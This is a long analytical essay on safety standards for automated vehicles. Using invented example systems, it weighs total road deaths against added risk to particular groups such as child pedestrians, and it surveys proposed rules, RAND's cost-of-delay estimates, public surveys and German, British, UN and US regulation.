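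The *Consumer Autonomous Vehicle Bill of Rights* (2024), a draft by the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, opens with an even stricter rule. It would forbid automated vehicles to increase the risk of injury or death to "any person" inside or outside them, compared with similar conventional vehicles. Read literally, this treats each person as a separate category. System X fails this rule, and even System Y might fail if its software were worse than human drivers at noticing one man's unusual wheelchair. Nobody could measure that man's risk from crash records, so the rule can only work as an aim for designers.

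One philosophical argument for protecting categories is weaker than it first appears, because the people whom System X harms may not be the worst off. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) draws on the contractarian idea that social arrangements must work to everyone's advantage. This rules out making the worst off worse off to benefit people who are better off, and it implies that any differences in safety should favour those at most risk. In the earlier example, children who seldom ride in cars face about half the risk of other children under human driving. System X raises their risk and lowers that of the others. If only road risk matters, the principle favours this change, because it shifts risk from the children in most danger to those in less. System Y does better because it lowers the risk to both groups. The argument against System X is stronger if the children who seldom ride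 are also poorer, because poverty, as well as road risk, can make someone worse off.

### A high average and a floor

In June 2026 the American campaign group Families for Safe Streets, founded by people whose relatives had died or suffered serious injuries in crashes, proposed the Gain and Guard rule. Its *Safety First, Always* would require automated vehicles to meet two conditions before full commercial deployment. "Gain" requires at least a tenfold reduction in the rates of deaths, injuries and crashes compared with human driving, averaged across all the operational design domains in which a system is allowed to drive and weighted by the amount of driving in each. "Guard" requires that none of these rates be higher than under human driving in any single domain.

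In Streetsblog SF's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, the group justifies the second condition by saying that companies should not use excellent results in some driving conditions to make up for poor ones in others. For example, a company might have a superb record on freeways but a worse record than human drivers in the rain.

Both invented systems fail the first condition. System X is twice as safe as human driving and System Y about 1.5 times as safe, so neither could operate at full scale. The framework also has earlier, supervised stages. In his review *Ten Times Safer* (Changing Lanes, 2026), Andrew Miller, who contributed to the framework and endorses it, reports example thresholds of two and four times for pilot projects. A pilot with the lower threshold could admit System X, as long as no domain was worse. It would exclude System Y, even though only System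 Y makes every group safer.

Guard protects people in particular driving conditions, but it does not protect particular kinds of victim. Suppose that on residential streets in daytime, human drivers kill 30 children on foot and 60 other people, while System X kills 50 children and 30 others. Total deaths fall from 90 to 80, so System X passes. A regulator could define a narrower domain, such as streets beside schools at the start and end of the school day. If human drivers kill ten children and five others there, and System X kills 17 and two, total deaths rise from 15 to 19 and System X fails. The test therefore reveals the danger to children only if someone has defined a domain that covers the places where they walk.

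The tenfold requirement indirectly protects large groups of victims, because a tenfold reduction in total deaths guarantees fewer deaths in any group that now accounts for more than a tenth of them. In the running example, a system that met the requirement would kill at most 100 people, so it could not kill more car occupants or adults outside cars than human drivers do now. But all 100 could be children on foot, compared with 40 today. In the United States, the groups guaranteed an improvement include pedestrians (18% of deaths) and motorcyclists (16%), but not cyclists or children under 15 (about 3% each).

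Miller notes that the framework also requires a system to detect people equally well whatever their skin tone, age, body type or mobility device. That would address one possible cause of System X's pattern, but it would not help if the system detected every child and still passed too close to them.

He also argues that the tenfold standard is realistic because Waymo already meets it, citing 94% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But a tenfold reduction is 90%, so Waymo meets the standard for serious-injury crashes but not for injury crashes, where its 82% reduction is only about 5.6-fold. Because the rule also covers injury rates, regulators who applied it as written could not yet approve Waymo, the industry leader, for full deployment.

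### Several conditions at once

Koopman and Widen think that no single figure can show that an automated vehicle is acceptably safe. They propose six areas in which it must do well at the same time:

- a positive risk balance, measured against human drivers in similar conditions and similarly equipped cars;
- as little risk transfer as possible, and no net transfer onto disadvantaged or vulnerable groups;
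- almost no driving that would count as negligent in a person, together with skilled defensive driving;
- conformity with the industry's safety standards;
- no unreasonable risk from any particular behaviour;
- attention to ethics and fairness, including openness about crashes and clear responsibility for them.

System X fails the second condition if children on foot count as a vulnerable group. Koopman and Widen's examples of vulnerable groups include children and pedestrians, and System X kills fewer children overall and may kill fewer pedestrians. But their general concern is with any distinguishable group of road users, which would include children on foot. System Y has no risk transfer and a positive risk balance. The other four conditions concern how a system drives and how its maker behaves, so we cannot tell from a table of deaths whether either system meets them.

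A good record in one area does not make up for failure in another. Koopman and Widen compare this with criminal law, where a person who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". The comparison fits their condition on negligence, since courts judge a driver's conduct case by case, but it fits risk transfer less well. System X might obey every traffic law and still kill more children because it is slower to detect them. Regulators approve medicines and roads partly on statistics, even though a court would not acquit a driver on them.

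They argue largely from what the public will accept. They think people would be unlikely to tolerate a halving of deaths if every remaining victim were a child getting on or off a school bus. Like Koopman's prediction about deaths on school crossings, this does not settle whether people would be right to object. They also acknowledge that avoiding risk transfer could reduce the safety the technology might otherwise provide. For example, one of their suggestions is a car that may act to reduce the harm in a coming crash but may never steer into anyone who was not already in danger. It would hit a tree, perhaps killing several passengers, rather than swerve and kill one pedestrian.

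Waymo's internal approval process is a working example of separate conditions. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 criteria that the company considers before releasing new software. One compares predicted crash rates with a human benchmark. Another assesses behaviour near vulnerable road users by combining the crash figures with a qualitative review of notable incidents. This criterion covers pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, but its description does not mention separate results for children. Waymo has not published the pass marks, so outsiders cannot tell whether software that behaved like System X would pass.

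### Bans and totals

The rule against making any category worse off can lead to many more deaths. A version of System X that killed 41 children on foot instead of 60 would kill 481 people in all, 519 fewer than human drivers, but it would still fail the rule because it killed one more child on foot than human drivers do. Rejecting the original System X means 500 more deaths if human driving continues, but only 150 more if System Y is available. A strict rule is therefore easier to defend when there is a safer alternative.

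A rule could also allow added deaths but give them extra weight. Suppose each death above the human level in any category counts *k* times, while other deaths count once. System X prevents 520 deaths and adds 20, so its net gain is 520 − 20*k*. System Y's net gain is 350. System X is better than System Y while *k* is below 8.5, and better than human driving while *k* is below 26. The version that killed 41 children would easily pass, as most people would probably want. For children on foot, this rule gives extra weight only to increases in deaths above the current level, whereas a weighted total also gives extra weight to reductions.

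A ban on added harm also cannot rank the systems that satisfy it. System Y passes, but so would a system that reduced deaths in each category by 1%. Anyone who adopts the ban therefore needs a second rule for choosing between them, and the obvious one is to prefer the fewest total deaths. Together, the two rules rank System Y first and human driving second, and exclude System X. The combined rule is coherent, but it considers prevented deaths only when choosing among systems that add no deaths in any category.

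### Choosing the categories

Every rule that sets a floor for each category gives great power to whoever defines the categories. A company can hide an increase in deaths among children on foot by counting them with other pedestrians, and a critic can keep dividing the public into smaller groups until one is found to be worse off. Combining four road-user roles, four age bands, day and night, and three kinds of road already produces 96 categories.

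With that many categories, some will look worse off by chance and others really will be. System Y reduces deaths by 35% in each category of the table, but the reduction would vary among finer groups. If the true reductions followed a bell curve centered on 35% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 4% of groups, or two in 50 on average, would be in more danger than with human drivers. The chance that at least one group was worse off would be 87% with 50 groups and 34% with ten. If the ban were applied to 50 groups, it would therefore probably exclude System Y, which seemed to harm nobody in the table.

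Waymo's engineers had a similar problem when they tested how the software avoids collisions. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), they explain that there are too many combinations of speeds, vehicle shapes and road layouts to test them all. They used more than 13,000 representative scenarios in San Francisco and Phoenix, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. They compared the software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver in 35 groups of scenarios and in two broader groups, one for vehicles and one for vulnerable road users.

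In one group of simulated scenarios, with a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, a new software version hit the pedestrian more often than the previous version had. The new version braked early and hard, whereas the older one braked lightly and passed close by. The engineers made no changes because the new version still passed the comparison with the model driver and they considered it more cautious. They may have been right, since passing close to someone is dangerous even without a collision. But a rule against any deterioration would have blocked an arguably safer update, and the engineers found the deterioration only because they had looked at that group separately.

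One way to choose categories is to ask which groups a driving system might treat differently from human drivers. This is better than counting everything or relying on whatever police forms record. Children are smaller and harder to see, and wheelchair users and people on scooters move in unusual ways. Drivers of small cars also belong on the list if the software follows those cars more closely. Goodall notes that if those cars belong mainly to people on low incomes, a rule about following distance could be discriminatory even if its only purpose was safety. This approach keeps the list short and gives engineers a cause to investigate.

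Another approach starts with fairness and considers separately the groups who benefit least from the technology or have least choice about the danger. These include children who seldom ride in cars, though crash records do not identify them, and may include the residents of particular neighbourhoods. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that 11 of the 74 incidents in which San Francisco's fire department said robotaxis had interfered with its work happened near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. The Tenderloin also has an unusually large number of emergency calls, so we would need to know its share of the calls to tell whether a robotaxi was more likely to obstruct a crew there than elsewhere.

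Any list of groups chosen in advance will leave some out. The Center for Auto Safety's draft gives the example of software that reduces total deaths while killing only blond-haired children. No regulator would list blond children in advance, yet nobody would dismiss the pattern because they weren't listed. Regulators could base approval on a short list set beforehand and treat any other pattern as a reason to look at fresh data. If blond children were again the only victims over the next hundred million miles, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

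Miller suggests something similar for Gain and Guard. States would agree on a shared list of driving domains and on the minimum data needed in each before a bad result could count against a system. He would also judge each domain by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations, because deaths are too rare to judge by and become rarer as vehicles improve. The same approach could work for groups of victims. For example, a car could fail for repeatedly passing children too closely, long before there were enough child deaths to show up in the statistics.

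### Fixing or restricting System X

The rules so far are tests for accepting or rejecting System X as a whole. A regulator could instead ask for changes, which is closer to American practice. Koopman and Widen observe that NHTSA usually orders recalls for specific dangerous behaviours or defects and has not historically judged vehicles by their net risk.

Suppose engineers could reduce deaths among children on foot from 60 to 40, the level under human driving, through changes that caused *c* additional deaths elsewhere. Total deaths would be 480 + *c*. If *c* were less than 20, both sides would support the change, as in the earlier example of slower driving near schools. If *c* were between 20 and 170, people who want the lowest total would leave System X as it is, but the changed system would still kill fewer people than System Y. The ban would allow the changed system as long as the additional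 deaths did not push another category above its level under human driving. For example, if the change killed 100 more car occupants, total deaths would be 580 and no category would be worse off than now. Most of the disagreement between supporters of the ban and people who want the lowest total concerns changes that add between 20 and 170 deaths elsewhere.

The simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, in which cars accepted slightly more risk to protect other road users, give a rough idea of what adjusting the planner might achieve. If deaths changed in the same proportions as the simulated risks, then with the best result System X's occupant deaths would rise from 210 to 228, while deaths would fall to 179 among adults outside cars and to 47 among children on foot, bringing the total down to 454. With the worst result, the total would be about 491, including 55 children on foot. Either change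 would save lives overall, but neither would protect children on foot as well as human drivers do. If the main cause was late detection of children, engineers would need to improve the sensors or slow the cars down.

Restricting where System X may drive could do more. Suppose all of its additional child deaths happen on residential streets, and deaths divide between those streets and other roads as follows.

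| Deaths (invented) | Residential streets | Other roads | Total | Children on foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving everywhere | 195 | 805 | 1,000 | 40 |
| System X everywhere | 138 | 362 | 500 | 60 |
| System Y everywhere | 127 | 523 | 650 | 26 |
| System X on other roads, human drivers on residential streets | 195 | 362 | 557 | 40 |
| System X on other roads, System Y on residential streets | 127 | 362 | 489 | 28 |

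Keeping System X off residential streets would leave no group worse off than under human driving, and would save 93 more lives than using System Y everywhere. Using System Y on those streets would be better still, with fewer total deaths than System X alone and fewer than half as many deaths among child pedestrians. Choosing between the lowest total and children's safety seemed necessary only because a single system had to drive everywhere.

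The result depends on the invented division between streets. Real trips also start and end where people live, so a taxi that cannot enter residential streets has to drop its passengers at the edge, and some would drive themselves instead. If human drivers replaced System X on those streets, 57 more people would die there, even though 20 fewer children would die on foot. The restriction therefore recreates the same conflict on a smaller scale, unless a safer system is available for the streets where children walk.

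## Whether to deploy at parity or wait for a margin

Hardly anyone would object to System Y if it performed as the table shows, because it would kill fewer people in every group than human drivers do. Regulators would still have to decide when to allow a system like it onto the roads. Some people would allow it as soon as it was as safe as human drivers, while others would wait until it was two, five or ten times safer.

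If a driving system is less safe than people, every mile it takes over from them adds to the expected number of deaths. At parity it adds none, although different people may die. Once the system is safer than people, delaying it leads to more expected deaths, and how many depends on how much safer it is and how much of the driving it would do. A system 10% safer than people would have prevented about 3,700 of the estimated 36,640 American road deaths in 2025 if it had done all the driving, and about 37 if it had done 1% of it.

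### When human driving becomes hard to justify

Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue that selling driverless cars is unethical until they are safer than human drivers. They think human driving should be illegal once the cars put third parties at less risk than human drivers do. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but a person who takes the wheel from a safer machine endangers others for no good reason, as a drunk driver does now. Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to push the law in this direction. An injured pedestrian could sue a driver who had switched off a safer system, or a manufacturer that had fitted a steering wheel. They doubt that governments could ban driving outright, since people keep their cars for about a decade, and think governments are more likely to ban manual controls in new cars.

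Sparrow and Howard admit that "safer than human drivers" is ambiguous. A minority of young or reckless drivers cause most deaths, so a system can be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. Someone who judges policy by its total consequences would introduce it anyway, but someone who objects to trading one person's safety for another's might wait until it was safer than most drivers, or even than the best one. Sparrow and Howard expect engineers to close that gap quickly, and think governments should judge by total consequences in the meantime. But the gap matters for their comparison of human driving with drunk driving. Goodall's model driver, who crashes a third less often than average, would crash about a quarter less often than a system that beat the average by 10%, so she would protect third parties by driving herself.

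They also assume that the machine is safer for third parties in general. System X lowers deaths outside cars from 300 to 290, so the assumption narrowly holds, but a child on foot is safer near a human driver. A drunk driver endangers everyone on the road, whereas a manual driver in System X's country would endanger most people but protect some. The argument would therefore support banning human driving on freeways but not on streets where children walk. If System Y were also available, the argument would count against System X on those streets, because System X kills more than twice as many children on foot as System Y does.

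### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

The best-known estimate of the lives lost to delay comes from the RAND Corporation. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates yearly road deaths with and without automated vehicles. Users supply the assumptions, including how quickly people adopt automated vehicles, how safe those vehicles are at first and later, how much people drive and how much ordinary cars improve.

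In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, the two researchers compared allowing sales once the vehicles were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across 500 scenarios, waiting never saved lives in the long term, and in some it cost more than half a million. Over the first 15 years, the 10% policy did better in nearly all of them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios. (It also discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, a robotics company, and had worked on Google's driverless car, and says that neither he nor those companies influenced the research.)

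| | Sales begin in 2020 | Sales begin in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Year they account for 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In a simplified calculation where human drivers would kill 37,000 people every year, and adoption and safety rise in straight lines between RAND's dates, early sales save about 777,000 lives and late sales about 400,000, which is close to RAND's ratio. Early sales save only 53,000 of those lives before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Most of the benefit comes later, because early sales put more of the near-perfect cars on the road sooner.

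If developers could make the cars 90% safer by 2035 without selling any, and sales then began and grew as fast as in the late scenario, the cars would save about 533,000 lives. Learning therefore accounts for roughly a third of the gap between early and late deployment, and the head start in adoption accounts for the rest.

### What has happened since 2017

Driverless technology reached the American public mainly as taxis, in small numbers, and not through car sales starting in 2020. Waymo's cars had covered 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. The 100.6 million miles they drove in that half-year were about 0.006% of the distance Americans drove. A straight-line rise to RAND's 80% would have reached 12% by 2026. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, but the forecast was still far too high.

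Waymo (2026) reported 359 fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles than would be expected of human drivers at the same places, days of the week and times of day. The effect on deaths is harder to see over that distance, because human drivers kill only about one person every 100 million miles.

Waymo's record also counts against RAND's assumption about learning. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that the cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment. By the time its fleet had driven 56.7 million miles, a distance Americans drive in about nine minutes, Waymo (2025) was reporting 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, than its human benchmarks. The fleet still had to learn on public streets, and its record covers injuries in a few cities. A car that its owner could take anywhere might need much more varied experience.

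The slow rollout of automated vehicles doesn't by itself show that strict safety rules cause deaths. As Goodall noted in 2021, no American regulation set a maximum crash rate for these vehicles, so something other than a demand for near-perfection was delaying their deployment.

### Early victims and later beneficiaries

Koopman and Widen describe a possible transfer of risk between generations of road users. If a company exposes people to more danger now so that its cars can learn, those who die will not share in the later benefits. They also ask how heavily to discount future benefits that may never come.

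Suppose, for example, that the table covers one year and that engineers would learn from three years of deployment how to make System X as safe for children on foot as System Y. Over those three years, 60 more children would die than with human drivers. After that, 14 fewer would die each year, so it would take a little over four years to offset the additional deaths. If the improvement had only an even chance of happening, the expected reduction in deaths would take more than eight years to offset them. Many of the children saved would have been too young to walk to school when the others died.

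This is a good objection to deploying a system that is worse for somebody. It is much weaker against System Y, which makes both early and later road users safer in every group. If the estimates are right, early road users don't need a margin to protect them from being sacrificed for later ones.

Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* (December 2025) presents two comparisons with medicine that support opposite conclusions. A neurosurgeon argued in the New York Times that doctors end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical, and that driverless cars have reached that point. A co-author of a forthcoming book on driverless cars replied, in effect, that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. But a drug trial compares treated patients with untreated ones, so deaths among treated patients are not enough to condemn the treatment.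 The neurosurgeon's comparison is also incomplete, because Waymo's data provide little evidence about deaths and no separate rate for children. Unlike patients in a trial, pedestrians are also not asked for their consent.

Zipper objects that there are many better ways to prevent road deaths, even if robotaxis prove safer than human drivers. A city can lower its speed limits, for example, without waiting for new software. That is a reason not to rely on driverless cars alone, but it justifies delaying them only if they divert money or political attention from the alternatives.

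### Backlash

Kalra told RAND that a public backlash after a crash, even one caused by a fairly safe car, could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. The full report, quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), suggests that "a middle ground" between deploying cars that are 10% safer than human drivers and waiting for nearly perfect ones may save the most lives.

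In the straight-line version of RAND's scenarios, a backlash that stopped sales for 20 years from 2020 would reduce the lives saved by 2070 from 777,000 to 400,000. Waiting five years to begin sales, with the cars improving on the same timetable, would reduce the total by about 118,000. By this rough estimate, if waiting removed the risk of a backlash entirely, it would be worthwhile only if that risk had been greater than about 31%.

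So far, public anger has hurt individual companies more than the technology. General Motors closed Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, while Waymo kept expanding. But those fleets were tiny. If autonomous cars that were 10% safer than human drivers did all American driving, about 33,000 people would still die in crashes each year, and nobody knows how the public would respond to that.

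### How much safer people want the cars to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in Tianjin, China. About half judged the risks of human-driven vehicles and the rest judged those of self-driving ones. Respondents read a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, and rated each as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the risks that the same proportion of people would accept. By this comparison, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, and the researchers call this the "tolerable" level. For half of the respondents to accept the risk of self-driving vehicles, it had to be about a hundredth of the current traffic risk.

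The method gave similar results in South Korea. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, surveyed 549 people there and found average ratios of 5.5 for deaths and 4.0 for injuries, compared with 4.7 and 2.4 in China. But people tolerate more danger than they say is acceptable. Half of the Koreans would accept human driving only if it killed no more than one person in 100,000 a year, but the actual figure was 8.5. Goodall adds that the Tianjin survey gave respondents American death rates that were only about a quarter of the real ones, which may have lowered the risks they would accept.

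In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, Nees (2019) asked 504 American drivers to compare a self-driving car with themselves. Of these, 81% thought they drove more safely than the median driver. The typical participant claimed to be safer than 74% of drivers, and wanted a self-driving car to rank almost nine percentage points higher before it could use public roads. Two-thirds wanted the car to be safer than they were. Goodall points out that many people never crash, so a car that had to match the safest 1% of drivers might never be allowed a crash.

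In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) tested whether people demand a safety margin from self-driving cars because they think highly of their own driving. In a representative American sample of 1,745 people, the median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. People who rated their own driving more highly wanted the car to be safer. A second survey, of 896 people, found the same pattern using percentiles.

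In the third study, the researchers told half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants lowered their ranking of themselves from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also demanded less safety from human taxi drivers, but not detectably less from self-driving cars. Overconfidence therefore seems to explain less than the first two studies suggested. People also wanted a self-driving car to be safer than a human taxi driver, a preference that psychologists call algorithm aversion.

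Participants in these studies mostly answered as drivers or passengers, and none were asked what safety margin each group of road users should have. People outside cars may want a smaller margin. According to *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues found that pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

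Recent American polls have measured comfort and choice instead of the safety margin people would require. In August 2025, YouGov found that 78% of 1,002 adults would pick a taxi with a human driver if cost and convenience were equal, and 9% would pick a driverless one. In a 2025 American Automobile Association survey reported by InsideEVs, 13% trusted self-driving cars, up from 9% a year earlier, and 61% feared them. Riding in a driverless car may make people much more comfortable with it. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 40% of people who had ridden in one would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who hadn't, though people who were already comfortable were probably more likely to try one. In a 2026 poll described in hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 32% would still choose a human driver if robotaxis were cheaper and guaranteed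 to be safe, so no margin would satisfy them unless they disbelieved the guarantee.

### The case for ten times safer

Miller, writing in Changing Lanes, defends the tenfold average that the Gain and Guard rule requires. He thinks a standard based on a competent and careful human driver is too low, given that human driving killed more than 40,000 Americans in 2023. He also thinks regulators have set a standard at the right level when some companies can meet it and others can't. In answer to RAND, he points to supervised pilots at two and four times safer, which save some lives and let companies learn while they work towards the full standard. The pilots would also give Waymo's rivals a way into the market.

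Even if a company can meet a standard, waiting for it may not be worth the lives lost in the meantime, because each further multiple of safety saves fewer lives than the one before. At the 2025 level of deaths, a system five times safer than people would prevent about 29,300 deaths a year if it did all American driving, and one ten times safer would prevent about 33,000. If regulators held back the first system for a year to get the second, the additional 3,700 lives saved each year would take eight years to make up for the lives lost during the delay. Pilot programs would reduce that loss only in proportion to their size. The tenfold standard is easier to defend as protection against mistaken estimates.

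### Uncertainty and values

One way to sort the reasons for demanding more than parity is by whether they depend on uncertainty. Some would disappear if a regulator knew exactly how many people in each group a system would kill, and others would remain.

A margin would allow for error in the human benchmark. If the benchmark might be 50% too high, a system has to look at least a third safer before anyone can be confident that it has reached parity. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on its safest, so comparing autonomous vehicles and human drivers on different types of road could cancel even a fourfold advantage. They accept that a very large margin would make such details matter less, but it may also be stricter than necessary.

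A large enough safety margin would also offset the deaths caused by extra driving. Geary and Danks, in *Balancing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine cars that are 10% safer per mile but increase driving by 20%. Where human drivers would have killed 30,000 people, these cars would kill 32,400. They would have to be at least 17% safer per mile to keep deaths from rising. Sparrow and Howard cite an estimate that driverless cars could add up to 14% to total mileage by serving people who can't drive now, including older and disabled people. A 14% increase alone would require a margin of about 12%.

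Margins of this kind should shrink as evidence accumulates, and they should be widest for the smallest groups, whose death rates take longest to measure. A margin in total deaths does little to protect those groups, as System X shows.

Even if we knew exactly how safe autonomous vehicles were, the loss of control would still be a reason to wait for a safety margin. In a University of Texas survey, TBD National Center's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, three in four Americans wanted to be able to take over if something went wrong. Drivers can slow down or stay at home in bad weather, and may reasonably want extra safety in return for giving up that control. This supports requiring a large margin before governments ban human driving, but it is a weak reason to keep driverless taxis off the road, because anyone who dislikes them can refuse to ride. Pedestrians control neither kind of car,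 so what matters for them is which kind is less likely to hit them.

Blame is harder to assess. Shariff and colleagues describe research on betrayal aversion, the particular anger people feel when something meant to protect them harms them. Many participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. They accepted almost twice the total risk to avoid a small chance of being harmed by the vaccine. A person may make that choice for herself, but a regulator who made it for everyone by delaying autonomous vehicles would have to justify the deaths human drivers caused in the meantime.

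Trust is relevant to both the case for deploying at parity and the case for waiting. In an experiment by Liu, Wang and Vincent, 292 Chinese students considered a ride with a taxi driver or a self-driving car, each as safe as the average human driver. They accepted the risk of the self-driving car less readily, and lower trust explained the difference better than fear did. Better evidence may help if people distrust the safety figures, but it may not if they distrust the companies or object to machines having power over life and death.

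Values can also be a reason to accept a smaller margin. Geary and Danks suggest that regulators might approve cars before they reach parity because blind and older people would gain so much independence. Other road users would then bear extra risk for someone else's mobility, as they already do in existing traffic.

Regulators could expand deployment gradually instead of choosing a single date for full deployment. Geary and Danks also propose tying the size of the fleet to its safety record, for example by licensing another 10,000 vehicles for each percentage point of improvement in safety. A small fleet limits the harm if the estimates are wrong, and the losses from delaying full deployment shrink as the fleet grows. But with a small fleet, regulators would be slow to detect a danger to children. At the 2024 rate, human drivers doing 1% of American driving would kill fewer than two child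 pedestrians a year, and a system 50% worse would kill between two and three.

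## How regulators treat a system that is safer overall but worse in one respect

No government has yet had to rule on a driving system like System X, but existing and draft laws contain tests it would have to meet. The table shows how it would probably do on them.

| Jurisdiction | Test | System X |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, ethics rules of 2017 | Less harm than human driving, and lower risk for every road user if software minimises the number of victims | Passes the first part, fails the second |
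| Germany, law of 2021 | Software that avoids and reduces harm without weighing victims by personal characteristics | Could pass |
| Great Britain, Act of 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and safer roads overall | Passes on total deaths |
| Great Britain, draft principles of 2026 | No disproportionate increase in risk to any group | Probably fails |
| United Nations, regulation of 2026 | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver, with no unreasonable risk | Passes on total deaths, but could fail on unreasonable risk |
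| United States, federal defect law | No defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety | Could operate, but might face a recall |

### Germany

*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by a 14-member commission appointed by Germany's transport minister, sets out 20 ethical rules for automated driving. Rule 2 requires a positive risk balance, meaning less harm than human driving causes, which System X easily achieves. But the same rule puts the protection of individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations", and rule 9 limits how a car may reduce harm when an accident is unavoidable. Its software may not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and it may not offset one victim against another. Rule 9 also prohibits people who help to create the risks of traffic from sacrificing "non-involved parties".

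Rule 9 also accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, which seems to contradict the ban on offsetting victims. The commission's answer depends on whether the victims are identifiable. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the military shoot down a hijacked airliner, because this would have used the innocent passengers merely as a means of saving others. But a programmer does not know whom the car will hit. The commission therefore thought that programmers could lawfully minimise the number of victims if this reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin defended driverless cars in much the same way, and Nida-Rümelin spoke to the commission.

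System X would not meet this condition, because it puts children who seldom ride in cars in more danger. System Y would, since it lowers the risk in every category by 35%. (If "equal measure" meant the same absolute reduction for everyone, almost no safety improvement would qualify, so the commission presumably meant that everyone should benefit.)

However, the condition concerns software programmed to minimise the number of victims. It applies less clearly if System X kills more children only because its sensors detect them late. Rule 5 is more relevant there because it calls for defensive driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Engineers could still make System X slow down near schools, because the ban on distinguishing people by age covers only accidents the car can no longer avoid.

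The commission's rules were advisory, but the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the bill for Germany's autonomous driving law, turned part of rule 9 into a technical requirement. A driverless vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that is designed to prevent and reduce harm and gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The bill's technical requirements set no maximum death rate, overall or for any group. System X could therefore comply, provided it was not programmed to weigh lives by age.

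German authorities would still have two ways to protect the children. An ordinance reproduced by Verkehrslexikon requires manufacturers to submit a catalogue of test scenarios, and the federal vehicle authority could check whether it includes children stepping out from behind parked cars. State authorities must also approve the area where a driverless vehicle operates, and they could exclude residential streets, although this raised total deaths in the earlier example.

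### Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and they should make the roads safer. Neither aim mentions separate groups of road users. System X would meet both aims on total deaths, because it kills fewer people than the careful drivers in the earlier example, although it kills more than twice as many children on foot.

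The draft principles go further. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened on June 17, says that better overall safety "should not come at the expense to safety of any groups". But draft principle 6 is weaker. It says only that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which could permit a small increase.

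Much depends on what "disproportionate" means. A regulator who looked only at children on foot would probably call a 50% rise in their deaths disproportionate. The version of System X that killed 41 of them would raise their deaths by 2.5%, and might pass. Someone could also compare the harm with the benefit, and argue that 20 additional deaths are proportionate to the 520 prevented. That would reintroduce the trade-off between groups that the department says it wants to avoid. The final principles could rule out benefits to other people as a justification.

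Even a clear breach of the principles would not automatically keep System X off the roads. The Secretary of State for Transport must have "particular regard" to them when authorising a vehicle, but they are not strict requirements.

#### Behaviour instead of numbers

The department considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results soon, the benchmark varies by type of road, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle has been driving for some time. Most of the ten draft principles therefore describe how a vehicle should behave, for example by anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with others, including children. The department expects roads to become safer if vehicles drive like careful and competent people.

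Examining how a car drives helps identify dangers to small groups, whose deaths are too infrequent to give timely warning. At the American death rate, System X would kill one child on foot about every 1.5 billion miles, but an examiner can see much sooner whether it slows down beside parked cars outside a school. British driving examiners have already adapted their assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping, which defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

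But a car that behaves well on a test may still have a poor safety record. It might give way to pedestrians at every crossing and still detect a running child half a second later than an adult. Examiners would find this delay only if they tested for it, and the general instruction to be considerate around children does not specify how.

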